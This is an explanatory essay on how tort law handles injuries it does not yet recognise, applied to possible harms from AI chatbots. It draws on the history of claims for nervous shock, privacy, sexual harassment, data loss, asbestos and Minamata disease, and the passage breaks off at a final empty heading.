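# Legal liability for AI harms the law does not yet recognise

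## What does it mean for an injury to have no legal category?

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. Careless driving that breaks a pedestrian's leg is a tort, and so are battery, deceit and defamation. In most tort cases, the parties accept that a court can compensate the loss, and they argue about what happened and who was at fault. Cases about unrecognised injuries are harder because they involve real losses that courts or statutes do not yet treat as grounds for compensation. Purely emotional harm was an unrecognised injury for much of the history of the common law, the largely judge-made system that the United States, Canada, Australia and other countries inherited from England.

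Artificial intelligence has revived the problem, partly because researchers still know little about the harm it does. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts guided, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. The report finds ample documentation of AI-made scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. They are therefore partly unmeasured harms, a term for harms whose size, victims or cause no one has yet established. The law can still recognise an unmeasured harm, since fraud committed with the help of a language model is deceit even if no one has counted most of its victims.

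### What a claimant has to prove

Tort law gives no general right to compensation for misfortune, or even for another person's bad behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, courts recognise a range of particular wrongs, and a claimant must prove every element of the one she alleges. Negligence, which generates the most litigation, has four elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, the claimant suffered damage of a kind that courts recognise, and the carelessness caused that damage in a way the defendant could have foreseen.

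The standard of care is objective. In the leading case, a farmer was warned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the risk but made it worse, and the hayrick caught fire and burned a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable. A software company's sincere belief in its own safety testing would not protect it either if a reasonable company would have tested more.

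Strict product liability depends on whether a product was defective, not on whether anyone was careless. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an initiative backed by the Ministry of Justice, has drafted a statement on how English law assigns liability for AI harms. As CMS's *UKJT consultation* summarises the draft, losses "usually lie where they fall" unless someone was negligent or had promised a result. The main exception is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which requires a claimant to show only that a product was less safe than people can expect and that this defect caused death, personal injury or certain kinds of property damage. The Act applies where an AI system is part of a tangible product, so it would cover a chatbot inside a talking toy. A claimant injured by the same chatbot on a website might have to prove negligence.

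Under either rule the claimant must still prove both general and specific causation. General causation is whether a product or exposure can cause this kind of injury at all, and specific causation is whether it caused this particular person's injury. Studies of large groups may establish general causation, but a claimant with other risk factors may still be unable to prove specific causation. The usual civil standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, under which a fact is proved if it is more likely than not. A claimant who persuades the judge that there is a 60 per cent chance the product made her ill therefore ordinarily recovers her whole loss, while one who shows only a 40 per cent chance recovers nothing.

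Damage is the hardest element to prove for someone with a new kind of injury, and the law defines it only vaguely. In the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey Plc*, Lady Black (2018) observed that no English authority defines actionable personal injury. Judges instead compare the injury with those in a few earlier cases. In 1963 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that steel dressers had suffered damage because silica dust had left tiny scars on their lungs. The men felt nothing in ordinary life, but the scarring had reduced their lung capacity and shortened their life expectancy. In 2007, in *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co Ltd*, the same court rejected claims by workers with pleural plaques, patches of thickened membrane around the lungs that follow exposure to asbestos. Plaques hardly ever cause symptoms and do not develop into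 disease. Lord Hoffmann asked whether they had left a claimant appreciably worse off, and he thought they had not. One man had become clinically depressed on learning his diagnosis. Psychiatric illness can count as damage, but his claim also failed because his employer could not reasonably have foreseen that a person of ordinary fortitude would react that way.

*Dryden* fell between these precedents. Platinum salts had sensitised three factory workers, who had no symptoms but were likely to develop an allergy if they were exposed to the salts again. Two of them lost their jobs, and the third said he had moved to worse-paid work. The lower courts treated their claims as claims for pure economic loss, which English judges do not generally compensate in negligence. The Supreme Court held that the sensitisation was a personal injury.

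### Who can create a category

Courts and legislatures decide whether an injury has a legal category. Medical facts constrain that decision without settling it, and a later court can take the category away, as happened with pleural plaques. According to the New Law Journal's *Pleural plaques case goes to House of Lords* (2007), people with plaques had had an established right to compensation for 20 years, worth up to £15,000, before the Court of Appeal ended it in 2006. The House of Lords agreed with the Court of Appeal, but the Scottish Parliament passed an act in 2009 to reverse the ruling's effect in Scotland. LawTeacher's *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co Ltd* records that the Supreme Court upheld the act in 2011. Plaques are now grounds for a claim in Scotland but not in England.

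Judges mostly extend the law by analogy. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, an American textbook chapter, gives the example of intentional infliction of emotional distress, a tort that American courts developed in the twentieth century from an older claim for "outrage". According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT's final statement looks to courts to adapt existing doctrines to AI incrementally, in the same way. Judges can do this only when somebody brings a suitable case, whereas legislatures can act without one and can reverse the judges, as the Scottish Parliament did.

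Regulators have a more limited power. They can forbid a practice by rule, and in some legal systems a person injured by the practice can sue for the breach. But the platinum workers still had to prove damage, even though their employer had broken health and safety regulations as well as its ordinary duty of care. Similarly, a rule against manipulative chatbots might create a duty that users could rely on but leave open whether what they suffered counts as an injury.

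### Five obstacles

People who say that an injury has no legal category may be referring to any of five obstacles, and a reform that removes one can leave the others in place. A hypothetical example helps to distinguish them. Ruth lives alone and talks to a companion chatbot for several hours a night over two years.

If the company withdraws the chatbot and Ruth grieves for months without developing a psychiatric illness, courts may not count her loss as damage, and she probably has nothing to sue for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "the continued availability of objects and people on which one relies" among the interests that the common law of torts does not protect.

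A claimant must sue within a set time, called the limitation period. If doctors trace an illness of Ruth's to the chatbot only ten years later, that period may have ended before she had any reason to see a lawyer. The steel dressers lost this way in 1963. Because the law already recognised their hidden scarring as damage, the limitation period had been running while they felt well, and the judges felt compelled to hold that they had sued too late.

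Ruth may be unable to prove what caused her injury. Suppose she has a breakdown in the second year, but she had also just lost her job and had suffered from depression at twenty. In that case, no expert can say whether she would have had the breakdown anyway.

If the app sent Ruth's messages to models from three developers and kept no record of which one answered, she could prove that a chatbot's advice injured her without knowing which developer was responsible.

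A harm may also be visible only across a population. Suppose yearly cases of an illness among a million users like Ruth rise from 1,000 to 1,100, and researchers rule out every explanation except the chatbot. The chatbot has then injured about 100 people. If nothing distinguishes them from the other 1,000 patients, each of the 1,100, including Ruth, can show only a one-in-eleven chance that the chatbot made her ill. Although general causation is beyond dispute, nobody can prove specific causation on the balance of probabilities, so all 1,100 claims fail.

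Even if a statute allowed compensation for the loss of a companion chatbot, Ruth could not recover any if the limitation period had expired. A longer period would not help her if she could not name the developer.

### People who never sue

All of this assumes that Ruth reaches a lawyer. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, argued that most injured people do not, and that sociologists of law had been wrong to concentrate on the later stages of disputes. They divided the path to a dispute into three steps. Naming is telling oneself that an experience was injurious. Blaming is holding somebody else at fault and believing that something might be done. Claiming is taking the grievance to that person or organisation and asking for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if the answer is a refusal, a partial offer or a delay that looks like resistance.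 Their example is asbestosis, the scarring of the lungs caused by asbestos dust. They wrote that it became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when shipyard workers stopped taking it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath.

People drop out at every step, but mostly at the early ones. Those who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, or to complain if they do. Class, education and social circle also affect who drops out. Some lawyers "cool out" clients by persuading them that a grievance is trivial or hopeless, and limited data suggested that lawyers treated poor and middle-class clients differently. Felstiner and colleagues concluded that if inequality has most of its effect before anyone approaches a court, fee waivers, small claims courts and other measures to widen access to justice may chiefly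 help people who have already named their injury and found someone to blame.

They acknowledged that naming, which they thought might be the critical step, is also the hardest to study. A researcher who wants to know why some sick shipyard workers do not realise they are sick has to ask about symptoms, and asking may make them realise it. They suggested working from group totals instead. If 30 per cent of a group exposed to radiation would be expected to develop cancer but only 10 per cent know they have it, the researcher can check whether those who know have had more schooling than the rest. They reported no results from such a study. Surveys of disputes do not fill the gap because, as *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* points out, they cannot capture many of the injuries that nobody perceived. The claim that many cases drop out early has reasonable support for people who noticed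 a problem and let it go, but it is largely an inference for people who never noticed one.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, describes hermeneutical injustice, in which a person cannot make an important experience intelligible to herself or to someone who needs to understand it. She cannot do so because there is a gap in the concepts people share, and the gap exists because some groups have had less than a fair share in making those concepts. Fricker's best-known case is a woman who could not explain why she had left her job, before anyone had coined the phrase "sexual harassment". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* adds post-partum depression, which women could not explain and their husbands and doctors met with suspicion until medicine recognised it as a serious condition. The injustice is structural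 and no particular person commits it, so the victim has no one to sue for the gap itself.

Fricker also has a milder case, closer to the legal problem. In Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, a man called Joe is being stalked and understands exactly what is happening. When he telephones the police, the officer asks about injury, threats and blackmail, gets a "no" each time, and tells him that it is not a police matter. Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, explains the failure by the conclusions a listener is ready to draw from a word. The officer took "harassment" to imply violence or threats, so without them the word did not help Joe. Ruth would have the same difficulty in a solicitor's office. If she says that it was like losing someone, the solicitor will infer that she is sad, but if a doctor has written "psychiatric injury", the solicitor will start to think about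 damages.

The two accounts differ on who stays away from court. On the first, those who stay away are people who think that what happened to them was normal or their own fault, and people whom friends or lawyers have talked out of complaining. On Fricker's, many of them know that something is wrong but cannot make others understand it, and they come mainly from groups with little influence in journalism, politics, academia and law. Among chatbot users, those groups would presumably include teenagers. Clanchy argues that a gap caused by one group's exclusion can also injure people outside that group, such as Joe, an educated white man. The history of emotional harm partly supports Fricker. CALI notes that the requirement of physical injury fell disproportionately on women, but some of those women could describe their injuries well enough and lost because of that requirement.

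The accounts also differ on what should happen once an injury has a name. If the missing concept was the main barrier, claims should follow quickly. If self-blame and lawyers who discourage claims matter as much, many people will recognise their injury but still not make a claim. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme on which a woman described winning damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. Felstiner and colleagues wrote that many of these grievances may have become disputes, but they did not say how many of the callers made claims.

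## How did courts come to accept injuries they had first refused?

Judges faced with a new kind of injury have often feared that one successful claim would bring hundreds more, as happened in Chicago. Lawyers call this the floodgates objection. Some judges feared false claims, and others feared more genuine claims than courts could handle or define. Courts raised the objection against mental injury, invasion of privacy and sexual harassment before accepting claims for all three. American and European courts now disagree about a newer injury, the loss of control over personal data.

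### Mental injury

A railway gatekeeper in the colony of Victoria let Mary Coultas and her husband onto a level crossing as a train approached. The train missed them, but the fright made her ill and she miscarried. In *Victorian Railway Commissioners v Coultas* (1888), the Privy Council, the London court that heard appeals from the colonies, refused her damages because it considered her illness too remote a result of the gatekeeper's carelessness. Sir Richard Couch added that allowing claims for illness caused by fright would make causes harder to prove and leave "a wide field opened for imaginary claims".

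Irish judges had already decided otherwise. According to Kelly and Goold's *Who's Afraid of Imaginary Claims?*, the judges compensated a telegraph superintendent named Byrne after a train crashed into the wall of his office, although he swore that "a hair of my head was not touched". The Irish Court of Appeal heard his case in 1884, and in *Bell v Great Northern Rly Company of Ireland* (1890) another Irish court followed it rather than *Coultas*. *Coultas* did not bind English judges either, and in *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897) one of them allowed a claim by a woman who fell ill after a practical joker told her that her husband had been in a serious accident.

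An English court accepted a claim for nervous shock caused by negligence in *Dulieu v White* (1901), thirteen years after *Coultas*. A horse-drawn van had crashed into a pub in east London where Mrs Dulieu, who was pregnant, was serving behind the bar. The van did not touch her, but the shock made her very ill. Mr Justice Kennedy held that she could claim. He would not bar every such case just to stop a few groundless ones, and he pointed out that judges and juries already sorted genuine from false claims by railway passengers with little or no visible injury.

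Kennedy could treat nervous shock as a kind of damage the law already accepted because, as Kelly and Goold explain, doctors of the time understood it as a physical disorder of the spine or nervous system, which could cause paralysis, blindness or miscarriage. Judges who rejected *Coultas* therefore saw a physical injury that had happened without a blow. Attaching the new loss to an accepted one was quick, but treating it as physical suited later cases poorly. Most modern claimants have conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder, with no physical damage they can show. English courts require them to prove a recognised psychiatric illness, which rules out ordinary grief like Ruth's.

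Kennedy also thought that a claimant must have feared for her own safety. The English Court of Appeal dropped that condition in 1925, in a case about a woman who died after seeing a runaway lorry heading towards where her children were walking. California's Supreme Court refused to do the same in 1963, but overruled that decision five years later in *Dillon v. Legg*, where Tobriner (1968) wrote for a four-to-three majority. A car had killed a small girl, Erin Dillon, in view of her mother and sister. The trial court had dismissed the mother's claim because the car could not have hit her, but had let the sister's continue because she stood a few yards closer and might have been in danger.

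Tobriner thought this distinction hopelessly artificial. He replied that courts test honesty in every kind of case, so the risk that some claimants will lie does not justify turning away everyone with a sound claim. He also rejected the argument that courts should refuse a clear claim because later cases might make it hard to draw a line. He told lower courts to consider how near the claimant was to the accident, whether she perceived it directly, and how closely she was related to the victim.

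Justice Burke, dissenting, asked whether the rule would extend to a beloved niece, a fiancé or a lifelong friend, and whether a mother's shock is any less real if she learns of the accident only when someone brings the injured child home. He predicted a "fantastic realm of infinite liability", a phrase from the 1963 decision. In *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), the same court turned Tobriner's flexible factors into fixed requirements, so a mother who reached the scene after a car had hit her son lost her case. Liability stayed finite only because the court accepted the kind of arbitrary line Burke had criticised.

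English law now draws a different line. In *Paul and another v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered three families who said they had become mentally ill after seeing a relative die or finding the body minutes later. They blamed doctors for missing a life-threatening condition. The court rejected their claims by six to one. It held that people who fall ill because of harm to a loved one can claim only if they witnessed an accident or its immediate aftermath. It defined an accident as an unexpected and unintended event that causes injury, or a risk of injury, by violent external means. The majority reasoned that courts can usually tell who was present at an accident, whereas a disease may develop over years. It also held that a doctor's responsibilities do not extend to protecting relatives from watching a patient die.

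Lord Burrows objected that this would exclude relatives in virtually all cases of medical negligence. *Accidents, Crises, and Events in the Supreme Court* (2025), a note in the Modern Law Review, argues that earlier cases did not require an accident and that the concept is less certain than the majority suggested. Devereux Chambers' *Supreme Court hand down Judgment in Secondary Victim Case* points out that, after the ruling, people who do witness an accident no longer have to prove a sudden shock or a horrifying event. The court assumed that everything the families alleged was true, so they lost because of the kind of event they had witnessed and not because of any suspicion of fraud. A parent who watched a child deteriorate over months of conversations with a chatbot would probably face the same obstacle.

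### Privacy

In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, used the law's growing protection of feelings to argue for a further right. They wrote that the common law "grows to meet the new demands of society", and proposed that it should protect people from newspapers that published their photographs and private affairs. No court had recognised such a right by name. They drew an analogy with older cases in which judges had stopped the publication of writings, etchings and photographs because it infringed someone's property or broke a contract or a confidence. Reporters usually had no contract with the people they wrote about and owed them no duty of confidence, but Warren and Brandeis argued that the older cases rested on a broader principle that also applied to reporters.

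In 1902 New York's highest court refused to recognise a right of privacy. A flour company had printed a portrait of a young woman, Abigail Roberson, on its advertisements without her consent, and she said that the humiliation had made her ill. The court rejected her claim by four votes to three. It reasoned that no precedent recognised such a right, that accepting one would cause a vast amount of litigation, and that courts could not say where the right would end. The decision provoked a public outcry, and in 1903 the state legislature passed a statute that let people sue anyone who used their name, portrait or picture for trade without consent.

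In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905), the Supreme Court of Georgia recognised a right to privacy without a statute, which New York's judges had refused to do. An insurer had published Paolo Pavesich's photograph in an Atlanta newspaper next to one of a sickly, ill-dressed man, and presented Pavesich as someone who had wisely bought its policies, though he had never owned one. Justice Cobb wrote for a unanimous court that judges cannot provide a remedy when a case is new in principle but must do so when it is "only new in instance". He thought privacy was new only in instance, because the law already restrained eavesdroppers, noisy neighbours and unreasonable searches.

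Cobb's distinction is weaker than it sounds. He agreed with the New York majority that every earlier case rested on some ground other than privacy, and disagreed only about how much a judge may infer from such cases. His better argument was that caution had not kept the law stable. Judges who wanted to avoid announcing a new principle had protected privacy anyway, by stretching the rules of property, trust and contract to facts they had never covered.

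New York passed its statute within a year of the refusal, but the statute covered only commercial uses, and the state's courts have declined to go beyond it. Georgia's ruling took longer to have much effect elsewhere, but other courts could build on it. According to *Prosser's Privacy Law* (Richards and Solove, 2010), Kentucky's highest court applied the right of privacy in 1927 to a sign announcing that a Dr Morgan had not paid a bill of $49.67, and a California court applied it in 1931 to a film about a reformed prostitute's past. By 1940, 50 years after Warren and Brandeis wrote, courts in 12 states recognised the right, and two other states had statutes. By 1960, the courts of 26 states had accepted it.

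That year William Prosser, the leading American scholar of tort law, sorted hundreds of conflicting decisions into four torts: intruding on someone's seclusion, publicising embarrassing private facts, placing someone in a false light before the public, and appropriating a name or likeness. Courts readily adopted his scheme. Richards and Solove think he gave privacy law legitimacy but also stunted it, because he offered no guiding idea that judges could use to develop further protections. They report a broad consensus that the four torts have done little about the collection and use of personal information.

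### Sexual harassment

American courts recognised sexual harassment by reinterpreting Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of sex but does not mention harassment. The woman in Fricker's example, Carmita Wood, left her job at Cornell University in 1974 after a senior physicist had repeatedly molested her. Officials refused her unemployment benefit because, they said, she had left for personal reasons. Women who took up her case in 1975 chose the phrase "sexual harassment" while planning a public meeting about it, but Wood lost her appeal.

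Other women had sued before the phrase was available. Paulette Barnes alleged that the Environmental Protection Agency had abolished her job because she refused to have an affair with her supervisor. In 1974 a federal judge ruled against her, reasoning that she had suffered for refusing the affair and not for being a woman. Judges in Arizona and New Jersey rejected similar claims over the next two years, and both raised the floodgates objection. The Arizona judge said that any employee's advances to another could lead to a federal lawsuit. The New Jersey judge warned that the country would need 4,000 federal trial judges instead of 400. All these women had described their injury clearly enough to sue, but the judges considered it a private matter.

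Barnes won on appeal three years after her defeat. In *Barnes v. Costle* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that her supervisor would not have made the same demand of a man, so she had lost her job because of her sex. Treating harassment as discrimination left an odd gap, because a bisexual supervisor who demanded sex from men and women alike would not be discriminating, as the court conceded in a footnote.

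The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon gave the argument a broader basis in *Sexual Harassment of Working Women* (1979), arguing that harassment is discrimination because it keeps women as a group in an inferior position at work. She also distinguished demands for sex in return for a job or promotion from harassment that makes the work itself intolerable. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that Title VII covers both. Mechelle Vinson, who worked at the bank, had not lost pay or promotion, but the court held that she could sue if the harassment was severe or pervasive enough to alter her conditions of employment. It drew an analogy with earlier rulings on racial and ethnic hostility at work.

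*Meritor* came twelve years after Barnes's first defeat, and Congress had passed no new statute on harassment in between. But Title VII's remedies were designed for people who had lost jobs or wages. Courts could order reinstatement and back pay but not damages for distress, so an employee who had kept her job and salary could win her case and receive no compensation. Congress added damages in 1991, capped at $300,000 for the largest employers.

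### Loss of control over data

The American credit agency TransUnion put warnings on thousands of people's files because their first and last names resembled those on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. A federal statute requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, and lets consumers claim $100 to $1,000 for a wilful breach without proving a loss. A jury awarded 8,185 people more than $7,300 each, mostly in punitive damages, for a total of about $60 million. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

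In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held by five to four that 6,332 of these people could not sue in federal court over the inaccurate warnings, because there was no proof that TransUnion had sent their files to any business during the period in question. The majority held that the Constitution requires a concrete harm, and that an intangible harm counts only if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised. In its view, a false report resembled defamation only if it had been sent to someone. The majority thus used analogy, which Warren and Brandeis had used to extend the law, to limit which new harms Congress could let people sue over in federal court.

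The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation for non-material damage. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a claim for €1,000 by an Austrian man whom the postal company Österreichische Post had classed as likely to support a particular political party. The company had not shared this inference, but he said that it had upset him and made him feel exposed. The court held that claimants must prove that a breach of the regulation caused them damage, but that national courts cannot require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

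His position was close to that of the 6,332 Americans, since in both cases a company had kept an unwelcome label in its own records. He could recover compensation if he proved that the label had distressed him. The majority in the American case left open whether distress would have been enough, because the 6,332 had offered no evidence that they knew about the labels.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in November 2024, when it held that losing control of personal data is itself damage, even if the loss is brief and nobody misuses the data. Unknown people had copied data from Facebook by testing large numbers of telephone numbers in its contact search. They had published details of about 533 million users, roughly six million of them in Germany. One German user claimed at least €1,000. A court in Bonn awarded €250, but an appeal court in Cologne rejected the whole claim in December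 2023. The Federal Court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate.

### Testing the floodgates objection

Kelly and Goold dispute the usual historical account, that fear of fraud held back claims for mental injury. They argue that English judges after *Coultas* consistently rejected that fear, and that later writers gave too much weight to one memorable phrase. They accept that judges' fear of too many genuine claimants, for example after a major disaster, significantly affected the law. Their evidence is mainly what judges wrote, so it cannot rule out suspicions that judges kept to themselves. It also covers only England, Ireland and Scotland. In New York, a judge of the state's highest court predicted in 1896 "a flood of litigation" over injuries that people could easily fake.

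The feared flood of lawsuits did not occur in privacy law. Richards and Solove write that privacy claims were still relatively unusual 50 years after Warren and Brandeis's article. Complaints of sexual harassment did rise steeply, from about 6,900 in 1991 to almost 16,000 in 1997, after Anita Hill testified on television against a Supreme Court nominee and damages became available. But most complaints to the federal and state agencies never became lawsuits, and by the early 2020s Congress had authorised fewer than 700 federal trial judges for cases of every kind.

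Courts usually attached conditions when they recognised an injury, so these outcomes do not prove that the judges' fears were unfounded. A witness to an accident had to be a close relative, and harassment had to be severe or pervasive. Nobody knows how many people would have claimed without those limits. Privacy cases are the best evidence against the objection, since Georgia's court let people sue without proving financial loss and claims remained uncommon. But this may be because many people whose privacy was invaded never thought of suing, as Felstiner and colleagues would expect.

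Many genuine claims may also simply mean that a defendant has injured many people. Prosser wrote in 1939 that courts should remedy wrongs that deserve it, even if this brings a flood of litigation. The total sum is a more serious concern, because a company with millions of users could owe an enormous amount for a small mistake. If all six million German Facebook users received €100 each, Facebook's owner, Meta, would pay €600 million, or about 1 per cent of its 2024 profit.

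The courts would find it harder to hear six million separate claims than Meta would to pay them. Thousands of users did sue, and Germany changed its procedure in response. Since 31 October 2024, the Federal Court has been able to use one case to decide a legal question that many others share, even if its parties settle first. The first case it chose was the Facebook case.

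## Why has compensation come decades late, and sometimes before the science?

Fear of invisible or invented injuries cannot explain every delay. Asbestos and mercury left damage that pathologists could find at autopsy, and courts had been compensating physical injuries for centuries. Yet American asbestos workers won their first major appeal 75 years after a British inspector warned about the dust, and people in Japan are still suing over mercury that a factory stopped discharging in 1968. Compensation can also come before the science. In the 1990s, manufacturers of silicone breast implants agreed to pay billions of dollars, partly for diseases that a later scientific review could not link to the implants.

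### Slow diseases and missing records

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. Officials ignored the inspectors' reports without refuting them, according to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a sick man of 33 who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now taking more care over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

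Deane had pointed out that every unhealthy trade has some thriving old workers, so only comparative statistics on death or illness could prove the danger. Britain had no health study of asbestos workers until 1930, when Merewether and Price, a doctor and an engineer in the factory inspectorate, published an examination of 363 of them. A quarter had asbestosis, including 66 per cent of those with at least 20 years in the job and none of those with less than four. The overall figure was probably too low, because they examined only current employees and so missed anyone who had left through ill health. The government introduced dust controls and compensation in 1931, but had brought only two prosecutions by 1968. The controls applied to parts of the manufacturing process and did not protect the builders and insulators who used the products.

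Asbestos diseases are latent injuries, which appear long after the event that caused them. Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after first exposure, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. A manufacturer could therefore reduce the dust and say, truthfully, that nobody had shown the new level to be dangerous. By the time there was evidence about that level, the manufacturer had reduced the dust again and could repeat the argument. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". AI companies could make the same argument about each new model, since they replace their models far faster than factories improved their ventilation.

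Latency also made weak studies look reassuring. As Judge Wisdom (1973) recounted in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, researchers who examined insulation workers in American naval shipyards in 1945 found three cases of asbestosis and judged the work relatively safe. But 95 per cent of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, which was too short for most cases to appear.

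The New York doctor Irving Selikoff avoided this mistake. When a company refused him access to its records, he used a trade union's instead. In 1964 he reported that 339 of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure had asbestosis, and that they had lung cancer at seven times the normal rate. By then most experts also accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

Bans took another three decades. France banned asbestos in 1997 and Britain in 1999, and the European Union gave its members until 2005 to do the same. In the United States, a federal appeals court struck down most of a 1989 ban, and the Environmental Protection Agency did not ban the last type still in use until 2024. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch study for Greenpeace that estimated a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 of 52,600 expected victims. Greenpeace was campaigning on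 the issue, but the long delay between exposure and disease makes a large number plausible.

### Concealment

Some companies knew more than they disclosed. In 1935 the president of an American asbestos manufacturer wrote to a competitor that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Claimants' lawyers obtained the letter only in the 1970s. In 1953 the British asbestos manufacturer Turner Brothers asked an independent epidemiologist, Richard Doll, to study deaths among its workers. He found that those with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and the directors tried to stop him publishing.

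Concealment explains much of the delay in providing a remedy at Minamata, a fishing and factory town in south-western Japan, but not all of it. On 1 May 1956 a doctor at a hospital owned by the chemical company Chisso reported that local children were struggling to walk and speak. By November, researchers at Kumamoto University had blamed contaminated fish and identified waste from Chisso's factory as the likely source. Japan's food safety law allowed officials to ban the sale of the fish, but in 1957 the health ministry advised against a ban because there was no clear evidence that *all* the fish in the bay were poisonous. The European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*, a chapter by Yorifuji, Tsuda and Harada, notes that another prefecture had used the same law against poisonous shellfish in 1950, also without knowing which chemical was responsible.

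The university researchers identified mercury as the poison in July 1959. That October the director of Chisso's hospital, Hajime Hosokawa, found that a cat fed waste water from the factory had developed the disease. Chisso kept the result secret and stopped his experiments. In December it installed a treatment system that did not remove methylmercury, the compound that caused the disease. It also paid patients small sums of "sympathy money", under a contract in which they gave up any further claim even if the factory proved to be the cause.

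A second factory using the same process poisoned people in Niigata, on the other side of the country, in 1965. The government did not acknowledge the cause of either outbreak until September 1968, four months after Chisso stopped using the process. Hosokawa, who was dying of cancer, testified about the cat from his hospital bed in 1970. In March 1973 a court in Kumamoto ordered Chisso to pay compensation and cancelled the sympathy-money contracts.

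Harada had studied Minamata patients since 1961, and the chapter plainly takes their side, but Hosokawa's testimony supports its account of the cat. Concealment helped Chisso dispute the chemistry for years, but it does not explain why officials failed to stop people eating the fish in 1957, when they already had the university's findings. Officials at the trade ministry wanted to protect an important manufacturer, and they demanded proof of how the factory produced the poison, although proof that the fish were making people ill would have been enough.

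### Workers who could not sue their employers

From the 1910s, American states introduced workers' compensation, which paid injured workers limited sums without proof of fault and, in return, generally barred them from suing their employers, the most obvious defendants. Many of the early schemes did not cover diseases that developed slowly. Asbestos workers who wanted full damages had to sue the manufacturers, usually without having bought anything from them. This became much easier in the 1960s, when American courts began to adopt strict product liability.

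Clarence Borel installed insulation for 33 years, mostly in Texas. At the end of a day he blew dust from his nostrils by the handful, and he and his colleagues believed the dust dissolved in the lungs. In 1969, after doctors diagnosed asbestosis, he settled a workers' compensation claim and then sued eleven manufacturers. He died of mesothelioma before the trial, at which the jury set the damages at $79,436.24.

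The manufacturers argued on appeal that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. Wisdom replied that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert, keep up with research and test its own products. Doctors had recognised asbestosis as a hazard by the mid-1930s, and none of the companies had ever tested its products' effects on insulation workers. From 1964, some added labels advising users to avoid breathing the dust. Wisdom called that advice "black humor", because insulation workers had no way to follow it. He also rejected an argument that Borel had sued too late.

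Wisdom acknowledged that no court had decided whether this form of strict liability applied to occupational disease, but he thought the underlying principle was ancient. His reasoning resembles the Georgia court's in the privacy case of 1905, but Borel's injury needed no new category because the law already treated diseased lungs as damage. Borel had lacked a defendant he could sue and evidence of what that defendant should have known.

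### Who counts as a patient

The 1973 judgment did not end the dispute in Minamata, because most victims needed official recognition as patients before they could receive full compensation. In 1971 Japan's environment agency had told officials to presume Minamata disease in anyone who had eaten contaminated fish and had a characteristic symptom, such as numbness or a narrowed field of vision, even if the symptom had other possible causes. Applications rose sharply after the judgment. In 1977 the agency began to require a combination of symptoms, so numbness alone was no longer enough. *Minamata at 50* attributes the change to fear of the cost and estimates that it excluded tens of thousands of people.

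Officials did not consistently apply even the stricter test. By 1992 they had recognised only 316 of the 944 people who met it, according to the European Environment Agency chapter. They also had a financial reason for caution, because Kumamoto Prefecture had been borrowing since 1978 to help Chisso pay. In 1998 the Japanese Society of Psychiatry and Neurology concluded that the 1977 criteria were medically invalid. The Supreme Court held the national and prefectural governments liable in 2004 and favoured looser criteria, but the ministry kept the old ones. Governments arranged settlements in 1995 and 2009 that gave people lump sums without recognising them as patients.

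Kumamoto and neighbouring Kagoshima had 2,284 recognised Minamata disease patients in March 2025, according to The Japan Times. In April 2026 the Fukuoka High Court denied recognition to seven more people (Pressenza, 2026). Opposition parties introduced a bill in July that would have set aside the 1977 criteria, but it lapsed, as an earlier version had. The largest of those parties approved another bill in November, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Constitutional Democrats approve new Minamata relief bill* (2026).

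The agency's critics are right that the 1977 criteria excluded real victims, but under the 1971 test, a presumption based on numbness would have compensated some people whom mercury had not harmed, because numbness has many causes. A large survey in the 1950s, comparing fishing villages with places where people did not eat the fish, could have shown how many. Officials never followed up the thousands of residents who had eaten the fish, and university researchers did not make such a comparison until 1971. Adnkronos' *Japan to Begin Minamata Disease Survey as Early as This Year* (2026) reports that the environment ministry now plans its first survey of the coast under the 2009 law. The survey will scan the brains of about 1,000 people, 70 years after doctors reported the disease.

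### How repeated trials change a claim

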